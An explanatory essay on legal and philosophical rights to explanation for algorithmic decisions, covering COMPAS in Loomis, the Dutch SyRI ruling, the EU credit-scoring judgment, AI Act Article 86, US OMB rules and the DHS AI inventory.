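Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offenses over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. It also warned that such scores are not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, then ruled out probation, citing the scores, the crime and Loomis's record. The sentences came to 11 years, six of them in prison.

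Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the company that owned COMPAS kept the weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument without a dissent. Loomis had seen the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, including his 12 arrests, and could have corrected them. He could also have argued that the scores were wrong. But he couldn't see how the program calculated the scores from the answers. He would have noticed if a clerk had typed 12 arrests instead of 2, but not if the program had in effect counted the same arrest twice.

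The secrecy also meant that nobody in the courtroom could describe how the program used gender. Loomis said it treated being a man as a risk factor, and the state said it only compared men with other men. Neither side could prove its version, but the justices still approved the use of gender, accepting the argument that it made predictions more accurate.

The justices did limit how judges may use a score. It may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings: the weights are secret, the scores describe groups and not individuals, some studies have found racial disparities, nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population,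 and its makers didn't design it for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Considering the score makes a difference only if it changes the sentence, and then the defendant is in prison because of a calculation he can't examine. The court didn't have to address that situation in Loomis because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

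The warnings are weak too, because a judge can't tell from them how far to discount a score of 8. In the reliance experiments, telling people how accurate a system was changed their behavior only slightly. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Her colleagues had refused to let the company file a brief explaining the tool, and she wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem."

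### A Dutch system that the judges could not check

In February 2020, after civil liberties groups and a trade union sued, a court in The Hague struck down the law authorizing System Risk Indication (SyRI), which the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI combined different agencies' records on matters such as work, housing, debts and benefits, and compared them with a risk model. If someone matched, officials received a report that the person was worth investigating.

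The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could serve it. They still found that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, even to the court, arguing that people could then change their behavior to avoid detection. The judges therefore couldn't check the government's description of the system. The law also didn't require officials to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The judges saw a risk of discrimination too, since the government had used SyRI only in poor neighborhoods.

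The two courts faced a similar lack of information but put the burden of proof on opposite sides. The Wisconsin court required Loomis to show that the secret score had harmed him, while the court in The Hague required the state to justify its intrusion into private life, which it couldn't do with a model it wouldn't reveal. The Dutch judges made no finding that SyRI's reports were inaccurate, because they had no way to know.

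Loomis challenged only his own sentence, which the judge had also justified on other grounds, while the Dutch groups challenged a whole law. The Dutch ruling was also based on SyRI's lack of safeguards, so it didn't forbid the government to use software to search for fraud.

### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The leading European judgment on what a person must be told about an automated decision arose after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. It refused her even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

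The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out an automated credit assessment of a woman, argued that the logic was a trade secret. In February 2025 the EU's top court ruled that she must get an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

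The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, and sending her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't use it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Suppose an applicant needs 50 points and has 47, and three years at the same address would have given her five more. If she has lived there for six years, she knows the company's record is wrong. She doesn't learn how the company calculated the 47 points, so she could miss an error in them.

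If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. The ECJ also ruled on an Austrian secrecy clause, which datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* describes as illegal under EU law. A state can't decide in advance that business secrets generally override the person's right. The EU arrangement is better than Wisconsin's, where even the judges didn't see the formula.

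The right applies only to decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score counts as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee follow the score.

The GDPR does not apply to national security. Police work falls under a separate directive, which lets people see data about themselves but doesn't mention the logic of automated decisions.

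### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when an official makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of systems the Act lists as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and courts. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organization that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

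Laws that entitle people to reasons mostly require an explanation of the decision, not of the model. Suppose an office refuses someone a disability benefit. Its letter could explain that software marked the application as doubtful, and that a caseworker then read the file and refused the benefit because the medical certificate was too old. The applicant can get a new certificate, but he may still not know why the software marked his file. If it marks immigrants' files more often, he won't learn that from the letter.

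The EU AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, excludes critical infrastructure such as power grids. It covers policing, but EU or national law can restrict the right, so what a suspect can learn may depend on the country.

Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The right depends on which systems count as high-risk, so most people probably can't rely on it before December 2027. A lawyer might argue that it already applies, because it is in a different chapter from most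 of the postponed duties.

### American rules without a right to reasons

The US has no general equivalent. Its main rules for civilian agencies' use of AI come from an April 2025 memo by the White House Office of Management and Budget. Under the memo, a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a legal, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

Agencies must test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train staff, build in fail-safes, offer appeals and let users give feedback, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). They had until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using the systems. These requirements don't include telling affected people why a system produced its output, so someone can have a right to appeal without knowing what to challenge. Other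 US laws require reasons for some decisions. For example, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, so a rejected borrower may have a clearer right to an explanation than a traveler flagged by federal software.

| Rule | Who may ask | What they must get | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the EU court read it in 2025 | People subject to an automated decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles applied to their data | National security; policing, which has its own directive; restrictions in national law, including for defense |
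| Article 86 of the AI Act | People who consider themselves harmed by a decision based on a listed system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Military, defense and national security; critical infrastructure; restrictions in EU or national law, including for policing |
| OMB's 2025 memo | Nobody has a right to reasons, but affected people should have an appeal | An entry in a public inventory, where practicable | National security systems; limited pilots; waivers. Ordinary policing is covered |

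The national security exemption is older than the memo. The Brennan Center criticized it in a draft of the Biden administration's version of the memo, which also exempted the intelligence agencies. Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, argues that AI worsens an existing problem. National security officials already have few duties to give reasons, and courts rarely hear cases about their decisions. The government's own lawyers may not know which factors an AI system used, so an official could be unable to give reasons even to the few people with clearance to ask for them.

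### How Homeland Security filled in the forms

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a good test of the OMB rules because it uses AI to decide whom to stop, search and investigate. Its inventory listed 238 uses of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. DHS rated 55 of them as high-impact and decided that another 49 were not, although the rules presume that they are.

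One of those 49 is ELITE, which extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help immigration officers find people. DHS argues that ELITE's output isn't a principal basis for any decision because officers review each lead. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this kind of defense a fallacy. DHS could be right if officers confirm each address from another source, but the experiments on reliance give little reason to assume that reviewers judge independently of the output they review. DHS could settle the matter by counting how often officers reject a lead. If they act on 98 of every 100, ELITE's output is probably the principal basis for their decisions.

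Even when DHS rates a system as high-impact, its inventory entry can be complete but contain very little information. Mobile Fortify is an app that immigration officers use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the immigration agency ICE neither tests nor evaluates the matching models, which another agency operates. The entry addresses monitoring for harm to civil liberties with the statement "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gives no results or error rate.

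The Government Accountability Office found in February 2026 that DHS's AI inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, they objected that the inventory lacked enough detail to assess the systems' risks and effects. The auditors had checked whether the required fields were filled in, not whether the entries were informative.

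FedScoop found that when DHS revised the inventory in July, three months after OMB's deadline, it downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed. DHS moved a license plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" status, which can exempt a system from the rules. For an airport screening tool called Answer Engine, it marked the required appeal process as not applicable. DHS also retired the Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. OMB's rules did not entitle immigrants rated five to the reasons for their rating.

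DHS then made its own policy easier to waive. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Waivers must comply with the law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that they require no independent review or public notice and have no expiration date.

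### Self-advocacy and legitimacy

Philosophers who defend a right to reasons disagree about whether it belongs to the person the decision affects. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that it does, because people need explanations for informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after their own interests when institutions have power over them. Someone who knows the rules before a decision can plan for it, for example by paying off a debt before applying for a mortgage. Afterward, they can point out a mistake or argue that the rule is unfair. Vredenburgh thinks people need to know the rule and how it applied to them, but don't need a full account of the model.

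Vredenburgh's argument holds even if a black box makes fewer mistakes, because an applicant who is treated fairly but knows nothing about the rules still can't plan and depends on the institution's goodwill. The argument works less well for a model with thousands of inputs, because there may be no rule that anyone could state in a letter. In that case it counts against using the model, at least where people can't avoid the institution, but it doesn't settle how many extra errors would be worth accepting to get explanations.

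In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar bases the duty to explain decisions on the limits of political power. An official may use power over others only within her authority and by proper procedures. When she uses an opaque system, citizens can't tell whether she is respecting those limits, even if every result is correct. Lazar therefore thinks that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and not just to the person affected.

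CK's case fits Vredenburgh's argument, since one customer wanted to know why a company had refused her. SyRI fits Lazar's better, because letters to individuals would not have shown the Dutch public whether the government was singling out poor neighborhoods. Lazar's view also applies where secrecy rules out telling the person concerned. For example, an intelligence agency can't tell a suspected spy why software flagged him, but it can explain the system to a legislative committee.

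### Trade secrets, gaming and conflicts of interest

Institutions usually defend secrecy by citing trade secrets or the danger that people will game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue against taking either claim at face value. They treat organizations that make consequential decisions as agents that act on the public's behalf but have their own interests and know more than the public does. Such an organization may have a good reason for secrecy, or it may be hiding a cheap or biased system, and outsiders can't tell which.

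They define gaming narrowly, as strategic behavior that gets people good outcomes they don't deserve. By this definition, an applicant who hides a debt is gaming the system but one who pays it off is not, although a lender might call both gaming. Some facts are also hard to game. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, and a defendant can't undo an arrest by learning how much it affects the score.

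Their main idea is to look at the pattern of errors first. Take an invented benefits office that investigates people for fraud. If a needless investigation does harm *h* and a missed fraud does harm *m*, the office should investigate when the probability of fraud is above

*h* / (*h* + *m*).

If the public thinks investigating an honest claimant is as harmful as missing a fraud, the cutoff for investigating is a 50% chance of fraud. But the office gets credit for the fraud it finds, while honest claimants are harmed by needless investigations. If the office gives that harm only a ninth of the weight of a missed fraud, its cutoff falls to 10%. Many of the people it investigates will be honest, and it will miss few frauds. An outsider can see this imbalance from the error counts without access to the software.

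Cofone and Strandburg propose that such an imbalance, or a large difference between social groups, should create a presumption in favor of more disclosure. The organization would then have to justify the pattern or reveal more. They don't treat the pattern as proof of wrongdoing, which is sensible because groups with different rates of reoffending can have different error rates even under a well-calibrated score. Under their proposal, ProPublica's finding about Black defendants could have put the burden on the maker of COMPAS to explain itself, instead of leaving it on Loomis.

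Disclosure can also be partial. In their view, regulators can ordinarily require information such as the characteristics of the training data and key design choices without exposing trade secrets or helping people game the system. More sensitive details can go to a smaller audience, much as the EU court sends disputed trade secrets to an authority or judge.

However, the proposal needs error counts, which are often missing where officials have the most power over people. When a judge holds defendants before trial, for example, no one can observe whether they would have fled or committed a crime if released. An agency that investigates only the people its software flags can't count the frauds it missed. The agency also holds the records, so someone else would have to audit them.

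### What finance professionals put first

Banks have had to explain credit decisions for longer than most users of AI have had to explain theirs. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people in finance, including executives, developers and regulators, about how they rank ease of understanding against accuracy, compliance, cost and speed.

Accuracy and compliance came first for the interviewees, who regarded a system without both as a liability, however transparent it was. Speed and cost mattered less and mainly determined whether a system was practical. The researchers call ease of understanding a "gateway to adoption" because it affected whether staff trusted a tool, used it and could defend it.

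This appears to rank accuracy above explanation, but the law can make explanation part of compliance. If a bank must give rejected customers specific reasons, a model that can't supply them fails on compliance and is ruled out before the later comparison. The ranking is a good argument for putting such a duty into law, since organizations might otherwise give up explanation when it costs money. Twenty interviews can't show how common these views are, and the study covers people who use or oversee the systems, not rejected customers.

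The same incentives can produce explanations that satisfy a legal duty without informing the people who receive them. Evite and colleagues describe institutions experimenting with language models to turn a credit model's technical output into readable prose. They warn that the prose may be plausible without being faithful to the model. A customer could then receive a clear letter that gives the wrong reason for the decision.

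A regulator could check some letters directly by rerunning the model. If a letter states that $3,000 more in income would have changed the decision, she can enter the higher income and see whether it does. She could do this for 200 letters to learn how often the stated change reverses the decision, without publishing the bank's formula.
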